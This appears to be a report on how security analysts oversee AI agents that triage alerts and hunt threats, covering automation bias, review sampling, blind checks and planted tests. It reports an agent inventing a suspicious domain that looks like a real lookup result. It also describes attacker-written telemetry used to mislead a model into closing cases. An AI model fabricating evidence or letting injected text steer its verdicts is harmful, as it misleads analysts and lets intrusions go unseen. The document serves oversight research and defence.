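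In one exchange about a tunnel alert, the Companion listed a made-up web domain as suspicious. The domain followed the naming pattern in the alert but appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real result, so the mistake could have gone unnoticed. The analyst discovered it by asking where the domain had come from, the only request of that kind the researchers recorded in all the tickets.

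The researchers take the catch as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but one catch in one known case is consistent with almost any catch rate. They read every transcript, so they might have noticed a fabrication that an analyst had missed, but they were recording how analysts used the drafts and didn't check each draft for accuracy. They suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets. Those analysts would need to redo many, because even if they found no mistakes in the 38 benign tickets, the true error rate for benign verdicts could still be as high as about 8%.

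Time is another reason for caution. One analyst's median time from loading a ticket to closing it was 7.6 minutes, including the Companion's run time. That leaves little time to read the queries, though it may be enough for a routine alert. Another analyst said the Companion took over the dull steps and left more time to examine the ticket in depth. Both could be true of different tickets.

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody timed the manual work. The analysts estimated its duration from memory. One analyst said the Companion saved 10 minutes per ticket. This analyst's median time with it was 20.6 minutes, which is longer than the 8 minutes they estimated for a routine ticket by hand but within the 20 to 30 minutes they estimated for a complex one, so the researchers call this timing record ambiguous. The measured times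 also include interruptions, so the saving could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

These analysts also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they were experienced and were using an experimental tool at their own risk. The researchers expect caution under those conditions and say trust might change if managers formally approved the tool. Habits were already changing by the end of the study, when one analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Use peaked in week 15, in early August, after the last ticket the researchers coded. The figures therefore describe analysts who were still getting used to the Companion, and may not hold for the same people once it had become routine.

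With the screenshots, analysts could confirm the result of a lookup without repeating it. It is unknown whether they did more checking overall. The analyst who used to repeat the lookups by hand was doing a broader check, since a person who opens the log system may notice something the agent never searched for. If the screenshots replaced that work, analysts now confirm more results and explore less. Comparing how often they ran their own searches before and after the change would have helped show whether this happened, but three earlier tickets are too few for that comparison.

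### What analysts ask a chatbot

The Companion runs an investigation for the analyst to review, whereas an analyst using a chatbot runs the investigation and asks for help along the way. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot use at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks around the clock. They analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024.

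The largest group of questions, 31%, concerned commands. An analyst would paste in an instruction that somebody had run on a computer and ask what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. About 41% of interactions were a single question, and three quarters of the rest had only two or three.

Use was uneven. One analyst asked about 600 of the questions, and 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The two most common kinds of task stayed the same even when Singh and colleagues left out the heaviest users. Analysts asked fewer than 10 questions a day in the first months and more than 30 a day in early 2024. Returning users eventually asked most of the questions, which suggests that people who found the model useful kept using it.

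Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the decisions for themselves. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, likewise says in its account of the study that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. The questions analysts asked fit this conclusion, but the tool's limits could also explain them. GPT-4 had no connection to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it couldn't investigate whether a customer's server was compromised. Analysts might have asked for verdicts if it had been able to.

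Analysts who ask for an explanation can also get something close to a verdict. When they asked what a command did, the model often inferred its purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended further steps. Suppose an analyst asks about a command that creates a scheduled task, and the model replies that attackers often use such tasks to keep their access. The analyst still makes the decision, but with one explanation already in mind, and the model has no information showing that an administrator scheduled the task. Singh and colleagues didn't grade the model's answers or trace them to the analysts' decisions, so we can't tell from the study how often a wrong explanation led to a wrong verdict.

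They also matched 93% of the questions to at least one task, skill or area of knowledge in NICE, a US framework that describes cybersecurity work. This shows that analysts mostly used the model for their jobs. The framework covers so much, including clear writing, that a match is little evidence of whether they used the model well.

The two studies suggest how an analyst's role changes when an agent takes over the search. The analysts at eSentire had to decide what to ask next, and they considered each answer as part of their own investigation. At the university, the Companion asked the questions, and on most tickets the analyst asked nothing more. The comparison is loose because the tools, years and workplaces differ. But an analyst who no longer has to form the questions loses a chance to notice a missing question, which matters even more in a hunt than in triage.

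### What makes an alarm usable

Before language models reached the SOC, analysts were already explaining why they distrusted automated output. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, most of them British. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives but the team still had to look at them.

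The 99% false-positive figure turned out to be misleading when the researchers asked analysts what they meant by a false positive. Analysts use "false alarm" to mean an alarm with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alarm that correctly detects the activity its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate reason. Most of the 99% were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a fold-down side table known as a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so each sale set off an alarm about a database attack. The team couldn't turn off the rule without also missing real attacks.

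Hunting agents make the same kind of mistake when they describe a record accurately but overlook the innocent reason for it. How teams label such findings also affects how they should interpret an agent's precision. If two companies' agents flag the same authorised but unusual administrative work, one company may mark the finding as wrong and the other as correct but unimportant. The agents' precision figures would then differ even though they behaved identically.

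Alahmadi and colleagues distil the complaints into five properties: an alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable (REACT). Reliability suffers when a rule depends on details that soon change, such as an attacker's web address, or when its author makes it so broad that it fires constantly. An alarm is explainable if the analyst can find out why it fired. Some commercial tools described an alarm in one sentence and did not show the logic behind it. One lead analyst wanted to see the data that had matched the rule and a little of what came after it, because otherwise nobody could confirm that anything bad had happened.

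Analytical tools help analysts answer the questions they ask about a case, such as what else was running on the server. Contextual tools take account of what the organisation does. One SOC investigated a sudden lack of traffic on a Friday before realising that the customer might keep different working hours, as companies in Dubai do. Another spent time on a flood of unfamiliar traffic from a new security tool that the networking team had installed without telling anyone. Transferable tools can adapt to such differences between organisations.

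The Companion does well on several of these. It shows its queries and results, and analysts can adapt it. It falls short mainly on context, as the tunnel tickets show. Analysts in the 2022 study also most respected alarms from rules they had written for their own networks. Similarly, analysts often reused drafts produced under their own instructions. Analysts who write a rule know what it should catch and when it fails. But they also build their assumptions into it, and they may be the least likely to question an alarm, or the absence of one, that fits those assumptions.

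Misses are harder to judge than false alarms because analysts see every false alarm but few of the misses. The survey by Alahmadi and colleagues gives a small indication of this. Of the 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Asked whether the tools frequently missed real events, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

Workplace incentives also influence which way analysts err. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told the researchers that they tended to forward doubtful alarms, because a customer might blame them for not reporting them. At the university, analysts almost always made the Companion's verdicts less severe. An interface that corrected for one tendency could therefore worsen errors in a SOC with the opposite tendency.

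These findings come from a few SOCs, mostly in the security industry, and concern older tools. Only two of the 20 people surveyed used security products based on machine learning, so the advice about designing such products comes from experience with other kinds. The underlying complaints still apply to agents, because an analyst needs to know why something was flagged, whether by a fixed rule or a language model.

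### What analysts say about relying on AI

More recent interviews suggest that as practitioners hand over more work to AI, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that an over-reliant analyst would miss. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. They valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising news about attackers, but most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said that the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation.

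They expected to adopt the models anyway, because competitors were doing so. A team that adopts an agent under commercial pressure may have little time to find out how often its people accept the agent's mistakes. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines practitioners' discussions on Reddit, and the university researchers cite it as evidence of a similar mix of substantial use and concern about reliability.

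The interviews can't show how common over-reliance is, partly because the researchers raised the subject. They gave every participant a list of five risks, including over-reliance, and asked how serious and how likely each was. This is a sensible way to get experts to think about a design, but people will naturally discuss a danger that has been defined for them. Participants brought up prompt injection (an attacker hiding instructions in the data a model reads) without being asked, so those comments are better evidence of what they were already thinking about.

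Even unprompted answers would not give an error rate. If nine of 19 interviewees mentioned automation bias, the resulting 47% would be the share of people who raised the subject. Those nine might each have seen it once in a colleague, while the other ten might accept wrong verdicts every week without noticing. To calculate an error rate, researchers need to know, as Bono did, how many wrong verdicts people saw and how many of those they accepted.

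Survey answers about trust can miss some of the ways analysts rely on AI. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals about machine learning tools. Only 19% reported a high degree of trust in AI recommendations, and another 34% reported partial trust. One respondent wrote, "I trust it for correlation, not for action." Yet 84% said that AI had succeeded in reducing irrelevant alerts. These people may distrust the alerts that AI shows them but still rely heavily on it to filter out others. Omission errors would come from relying on that filtering.

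Boughton and Reid recruited mainly through LinkedIn and let respondents decide what "AI" meant. Only 68% said that their organisation used it in security, so the 84% either refers to a smaller group or includes people with no direct experience. The survey therefore gives a rough picture of attitudes.

Analysts may also find it hard to say why they made a decision. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a working SOC looked at real alarms from their own network. They judged 83% of the alarms correctly but seldom gave a correct justification. The figure could easily differ elsewhere, since the sample was small and came from one SOC. Still, someone can recognise a familiar harmless alarm without being able to say which record shows that it is harmless, and the university analysts may have done this with the tunnels.

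Analysts who can't name the record that decided a verdict would find it harder to catch an agent's mistakes, because they have little basis for disputing a fluent explanation that cites several records. This difficulty also weakens the evidence from interviews, since people who can't reliably explain a verdict on a single alarm may not know what makes them trust an agent either.

Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday warned in their review of earlier research, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, that more automation raises the risk of over-reliance. For *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), they surveyed 720 analysts about how much automation they wanted in two stages of responding to an incident. Analysts wanted either people or automation to do the whole job, and showed little desire for the two to share it.

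Reviewing an agent's findings is one of those shared arrangements, so many analysts may dislike the very task that human oversight depends on. Their preference is understandable, because a reviewer has to reconstruct somebody else's work and take responsibility for it, whereas analysts who do the whole job know what happened and can save time by handing it over entirely. The university analysts behaved in a loosely similar way when they either took a draft nearly whole or wrote their own, though they had chosen to use the Companion. Stated preferences also don't show how well people would do under each arrangement, since an analyst might prefer full automation and still catch more errors when sharing the work.

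In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), Tilbury and Flowerday advise SOCs to introduce automation gradually. They also propose four success factors for adopting it without encouraging automation bias: task-based automation, process-based automation, appraisal of the automation's performance, and training for analysts in the automated systems. A SOC would still have to measure whether following these recommendations reduces the number of errors its analysts accept.

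The other studies are most relevant to two of these, training and appraisal. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 57% of respondents had received no formal training in AI, although their organisations were introducing AI. The university analysts got a briefing on what the Companion could do, where it fell short and which data it could access. But nobody had independently measured the Companion's accuracy, so the briefing couldn't include how often a benign verdict would be wrong.

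## Choosing what people review and testing whether review works

To find out how often an agent's benign verdicts are wrong, a team needs people to examine some of them. It also needs to test whether those people would notice a mistake. Both take analyst time, so the team has to choose which cases to use it on.

### Four ways to divide the work

A person can approve every verdict before it takes effect, approve only consequential actions, review a sample of finished cases, or audit the agent's work later. These options take very different amounts of reviewer time. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 verdicts a week, 900 of them benign and 100 malicious, and in 20 of the malicious cases it proposes a disruptive action, such as disabling an account. Suppose also that each check takes 20 minutes and that an audit takes two days every three months.

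| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every verdict | Wrong verdicts of both kinds, before they do harm | Wrong verdicts that the analyst accepts; events the agent never retrieved | 333 |
| Approve consequential actions | Wrong malicious verdicts that would disrupt work | Wrong benign verdicts | 7 |
| Review a random 50 cases | Errors in those cases; a high overall error rate | Most individual errors | 17 |
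| Audit afterwards | Repeated mistakes, missing logs, attacks that came to light another way | Harm that has already happened | About 1 |

Approving every verdict would take more than eight full-time analysts. A common compromise is to approve only the findings the agent raises, which takes 33 hours, but then no analyst sees the 900 cases it closed.

Requiring approval only for consequential actions mainly prevents commission errors. In the backup case, the agent would have to ask before disabling the backup account, and the analyst might remember that the backup team was moving its job. But if the agent mistook a theft for a migration, it would close the case without asking, because closing a case changes nothing on the network. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* has a similar gap. The analyst decides whether to block, allow or monitor traffic, but may never be asked about an intruder whose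 traffic scores low at an earlier stage.

The last three arrangements catch different errors, and together they take about 25 hours a week in this example. For most teams, combining them is more realistic than approving everything.

### Graded autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1, the AI scores alerts and recommends actions, and people decide. At Level 2, it prepares actions and waits for approval before taking critical ones. At Level 3, it acts alone on defined tasks, while analysts review its work periodically and step in when it reports uncertainty. At Level 4, it runs whole processes, including hunts, and people audit it. Levels 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the four arrangements above.

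The framework also has a formula for how much autonomy (*A*) a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

*C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk, and *T* is the analysts' trust in the AI. All three are between 0 and 1, and the λs are weights. The human share of control is 1 − *A*. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed, and how certain it is.

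Mohsin and colleagues intend this to limit autonomy on risky tasks, but high trust cancels the effect. With both weights at 0.5, autonomy on the riskiest and most complex task equals the trust score, so a trust score of 0.9 puts the task at Level 4. An agent can also earn high trust despite performing poorly. If it explains itself perfectly, never expresses doubt and scores only 0.4 for performance, its trust score averages 0.8, which is enough for Level 3. A team that uses the levels should set a maximum level for each kind of action, whatever the trust score, and base any increase in level on measured errors.

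The levels and the formula are proposals. Mohsin and colleagues tried the approach in one case study, a simulated port where a team of attackers fought a team of defenders who had an AI assistant working mostly at Level 2. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They write that the assistant's misclassifications were rare, but they don't say how many attacks the defenders missed, and they didn't compare the levels. The study therefore gives some support for using an assistant whose important actions need approval, but almost none for moving it up to Level 3 or 4.

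Ndichu and colleagues found the same shortage across the field. Only nine of the 87 main studies in their survey used real SOC data or a working deployment. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support full autonomy for security-critical decisions.

### The best case for auto-closing

Without auto-closing, alerts often go unread. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If analysts chose which alerts to read at random, they would see about a third of the attacks. An agent that missed 40% of attacks would still show them 60%. Analysts don't choose at random, so the real gap is smaller, but an agent can be less than excellent and still improve on leaving most alerts unread.

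A careful agent might do much better than that. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent receives one alert and must search four days of recorded telemetry before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. In the paper's own system, AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict and a second independently looks for reasons why it is wrong. A third decides between them, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Based on the published counts, it wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 4,484 mostly harmless alerts would leave analysts about 50 false alarms to read, instead of nearly 1,500 alerts.

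Some systems also close alerts based on earlier human decisions, so a person has at least judged the pattern, if not the individual alert. AACT imitates what analysts did with similar alerts, and *CORTEX* (2025) describes it as having a low rate of missed attacks. With DeepCASE, analysts label a whole group of similar events at once. Ndichu and colleagues report that it cut the workload by about 90% in a test that included real company data.

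### The best case against it

If an agent closes an alert by mistake, the "harmless" label may mislead a later investigation, whereas an unread alert remains an open question. An agent's mistakes also tend to repeat. Two analysts might make different assumptions about a strange login, but an agent is likely to make the same assumption in every similar case, so an intruder who finds a mistaken one can exploit it again.

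Tsegai and colleagues also tested five common ways of organising a language model's investigation. The best missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert. When searches for activity surrounding an attack alert returned nothing, four of the five approaches closed the alert at least 88% of the time. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One self-checking approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

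These failure rates may overstate the danger. Nearly all the attack alerts came from automated scans of a website, which some analysts would reasonably close because such scans are common. But the large share of scans also weakens AIDA's result. Two detection rules, both about failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA, missing only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Only two alerts concerned an intruder gaining extra privileges, which matters far more than a scan, yet missing both would have added less than one percentage point to the miss rate.

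In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, auto-closing saved the most time and caught the fewest attacks. Auto-closing is easiest to justify for narrow, frequent kinds of alert that the team understands well, such as the sale of drop tables. The agent should never close an alert only because a search found nothing. Ndichu and colleagues sensibly also require a log that nobody can alter, reasons that an investigator can read, and limits on the agent's authority that the system enforces. When a hunt finds nothing, the record should list what the agent searched and leave out the word "benign", because there is no case to close.

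### Sampling the cases that nobody read

A team that closes cases automatically can check a random sample of them. If a share *p* of all the automatically closed cases are missed attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher share would make finding none less likely, so if the team finds no missed attacks, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on *p*. For a sample of *n* cases with no missed attacks, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

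There may be no missed attacks among the 10,000 closures, but the sample can't rule out a miss rate of up to 1%, or about 100 attacks.

This is useful for phishing emails, where attacks are fairly common, but nearly worthless for rarer attacks. In the SOC where about one in 10,000 alerts came from a true attack, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would still produce a clean sample of 300 about 97% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean cases, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes per case.

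The team can find more misses without reviewing more cases by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. The results of Tsegai and colleagues suggest focusing on closures that followed an empty search. For example, if 10,000 closures include 10 missed attacks, and eight of those are among 1,000 closures that followed an empty search, a random sample of 300 from all 10,000 has a 26% chance of containing at least one miss. Drawing all 300 from the 1,000 raises that chance to 94%. The team should still sample some of the other closures, because its guess about where the misses are could be wrong. To estimate the overall miss rate, it has to weight each group's miss rate by the number of closures in that group.

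Hunts are harder to sample because there are fewer of them and reviewers have to repeat each one with different queries, and preferably different logs. If 190 hunts in a year found nothing and reviewers repeat 20 without finding an intruder, up to about 25 of the 190 could still have missed one. Reviewers can still learn other things from each repeat, such as that the agent never searched the branch offices' logs.

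### Blind second review

All these figures assume that reviewers catch every missed attack in the sample. If they catch only a share *d*, the upper bound has to be divided by *d*. With the catch rates from Bono's phishing trial, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 185 misses in 10,000 closures if reviewers see the agent's verdict (*d* = 54%), and up to about 120 if they don't (*d* = 83%).

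For this reason, the second reviewer shouldn't see the agent's verdict, its explanation or the first analyst's decision. The team should also mix in cases that the agent flagged, because a reviewer who knows that the pile contains only closed cases also knows what the agent decided. Adding flagged cases also makes attacks less rare in the pile, so reviewers are less likely to stop expecting them.

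A blind reviewer should also start from the original alert and the full telemetry rather than the records the agent selected. AIDA's second agent works separately from the first for a similar reason. Self-checking approaches, in which an agent rereads its own reasoning, illustrate the risk of reviewing without that separation.

Blind review takes more time than the first reading alone. Bono's analysts called 35% of the harmless emails malicious when they saw no verdict. At that rate, reviewing 300 harmless closures would produce 105 disagreements with the agent, and a third person would have to settle them. Reviewers with more time and better evidence should raise fewer false alarms, but a team that plans only for the first reading will run out of time.

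### Planted cases and simulated attacks

A team can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors for them to find. The simplest way is to mix findings that contain known mistakes with the real ones, as Bono did with emails. This tests only the analyst. To test the agent and the analyst together, the team can stage a harmless imitation of an attack on its network or insert records of an attack into the telemetry.

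*SAIBERSOC* (2020) presents a way to test analysts' reviews in a working SOC. Software assembles an attack from a library of recorded traces and injects it into the network traffic. The analysts don't know the type of attack, when it will come or which machines will be involved. They investigate as usual, and the software compares their report with what it injected. A team that doesn't want tests in its live systems can use recorded background traffic instead.

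The method predates hunting agents, and the analysts start investigating after something detects the attack. To test a hunt, the team would have to choose attacks that trigger no alert.

The results are most useful if the team records each step. Suppose it runs 40 simulated attacks, and the agent reports 28 and misses 12. Analysts confirm 25 of the reported attacks and find three of the missed ones on their own. The agent and analysts together catch 28 of 40, or 70%, the same as the agent alone. Review added nothing to the number of attacks caught in this test, although it may have removed false alarms. The total alone would not show that the analysts found three missed attacks but also rejected three correct findings. With only 40 attacks, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

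Simulated attacks also help analysts interpret hunts that find nothing, because the share of simulated attacks that the agent finds is a direct estimate of how likely its search was to catch an intruder. The estimate is probably too high, because people can only simulate attacks they know about. Someone in charge has to know about each test, so that nobody shuts down a server in response to a simulated attack.

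### What to measure

How often analysts agree with the agent is a poor measure of review, because it counts good and bad decisions together. Many teams may still track it because they can count it without knowing who was right. Three analysts might each review the same 100 findings, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. If the first accepts everything, that analyst agrees with the agent 100% of the time and misses every error. If the second rejects only the 10 wrong findings and the third rejects only 10 correct ones, both have the same 90% agreement rate, although the second made no mistakes and the third made 20.

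| Analyst | Agreement with the agent | Wrong findings accepted | Correct findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejects only the wrong ones | 90% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejects 10 correct ones | 90% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 |

The best and worst analysts in the table agree with the agent equally often, and the analyst who never checks agrees most often. Agreement also rises when the agent improves, even if analysts have stopped reading its findings. A team should therefore record the last two columns of the table separately, and it needs planted cases or blind reviews to know which findings were wrong.

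It should also record which evidence analysts opened, and in particular whether they opened the record that could have changed the verdict, such as the server list in the backup case. A count of clicks is a poor measure, because an analyst can open six links without reading any. If analysts open that record and still accept a wrong finding, they may need training or a clearer display. If they never open it, the link may be hard to find, or they may have no time.

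To measure time savings, Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the time a case takes by hand by the total time it takes with AI. The total includes the AI's running time, the time to verify its output, the time lost switching between tools, and the time for any work left over. If a manual investigation takes 30 minutes and these four take 5, 6, 2 and 7 minutes, the ratio is 1.5. If the analyst stops verifying, the ratio rises to 2.1. A manager who looked only at speed would see an improvement, so the team should report time together with the share of wrong findings that analysts accepted.

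### Feedback that repeats the agent's mistakes

Analysts' decisions often go back into the agent as training data or as new rules about what to ignore. This works well when the decisions are right, but when an analyst accepts a wrong benign verdict, the agent's mistake is fed back to it as a decision confirmed by an analyst.

If 1,000 benign verdicts include 20 missed attacks and analysts catch 54% of them, as in the phishing trial, about nine attacks go into the training data as harmless. The next version may then close similar cases with more confidence, and analysts who see that confidence may question the verdicts less. Auto-closed cases are worse because nobody has reviewed them. If the team labels them harmless because nobody complained, the agent is learning from its own verdicts.

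A system like AACT, which copies analysts, will also copy the mistakes they make when they are tired. If its developers measure missed attacks against the analysts' labels, an attack that both the system and the analysts missed counts as a correct closure. Ndichu and colleagues warn about tired analysts' labels and about "suppression drift", in which a system gradually learns to hide more than it should. They want a feedback process that people can audit, and note that nobody has fully worked one out yet.

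Until then, a team can note with each label whether the analyst saw the agent's verdict first, which records they opened, and whether anyone confirmed the outcome, for example by phoning the machine's owner. It can then train on the confirmed labels and test each new version on blind-reviewed cases that it never uses for training.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Blind review works only if analysts can still investigate without the agent. The best-known warning that they could lose this ability comes from medicine, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced a tool that points out possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least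 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study covered 1,443 procedures, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. But patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without the tool after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before. The study also compared only the three months before and after the introduction, which is a short period.

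A later trial in Norway didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the tool and 27.2% after losing it. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to exclude a fall of up to about five points. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

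Two studies with different designs and measures don't settle the matter even for colonoscopy, and comparable measurements of security analysts are hard to find. The university analyst who no longer worked tickets without the Companion had changed a habit, but may or may not have lost skill. A SOC could check whether its analysts' skills change by giving them planted cases to solve alone before it introduces an agent, and similar cases every few months afterwards. Blind second reviews also give analysts regular practice without the agent, so it makes sense to share them among the whole team.

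### Text that attackers write

Outsiders write some of the text in an organisation's telemetry, such as email subject lines, file names and the contents of web requests. A language model reads this text along with its instructions, so an attacker can use the text to try to influence the model's conclusions. Ndichu and colleagues consider this an acute risk as models become able to use tools and start automatic responses.

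If reviewers find no mistakes in a sample of the cases that the agent closed last month, they still can't assume it will do as well this month. If an attacker finds a way to get cases closed, the miss rate can rise at once, and only for the cases that matter most. Simulated attacks should therefore include attempts to mislead the agent. Requiring approval for consequential actions limits the damage if the agent is misled into acting, but doesn't help if it is misled into closing a case. A second model that reads the same text may be misled too, so a reviewer should look for evidence that the attacker couldn't have written, such as the company's own list of servers.

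### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Most hunting agents probably fall outside this rule, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to recital 55, which guides the interpretation of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A hunting agent could still be high-risk because of another use, such as monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour, which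 belongs to a different high-risk category.

Where Article 14 does apply, awareness is a modest standard. Bono told his analysts how often the agent's benign verdicts were wrong, and they still accepted 46% of the planted wrong verdicts.
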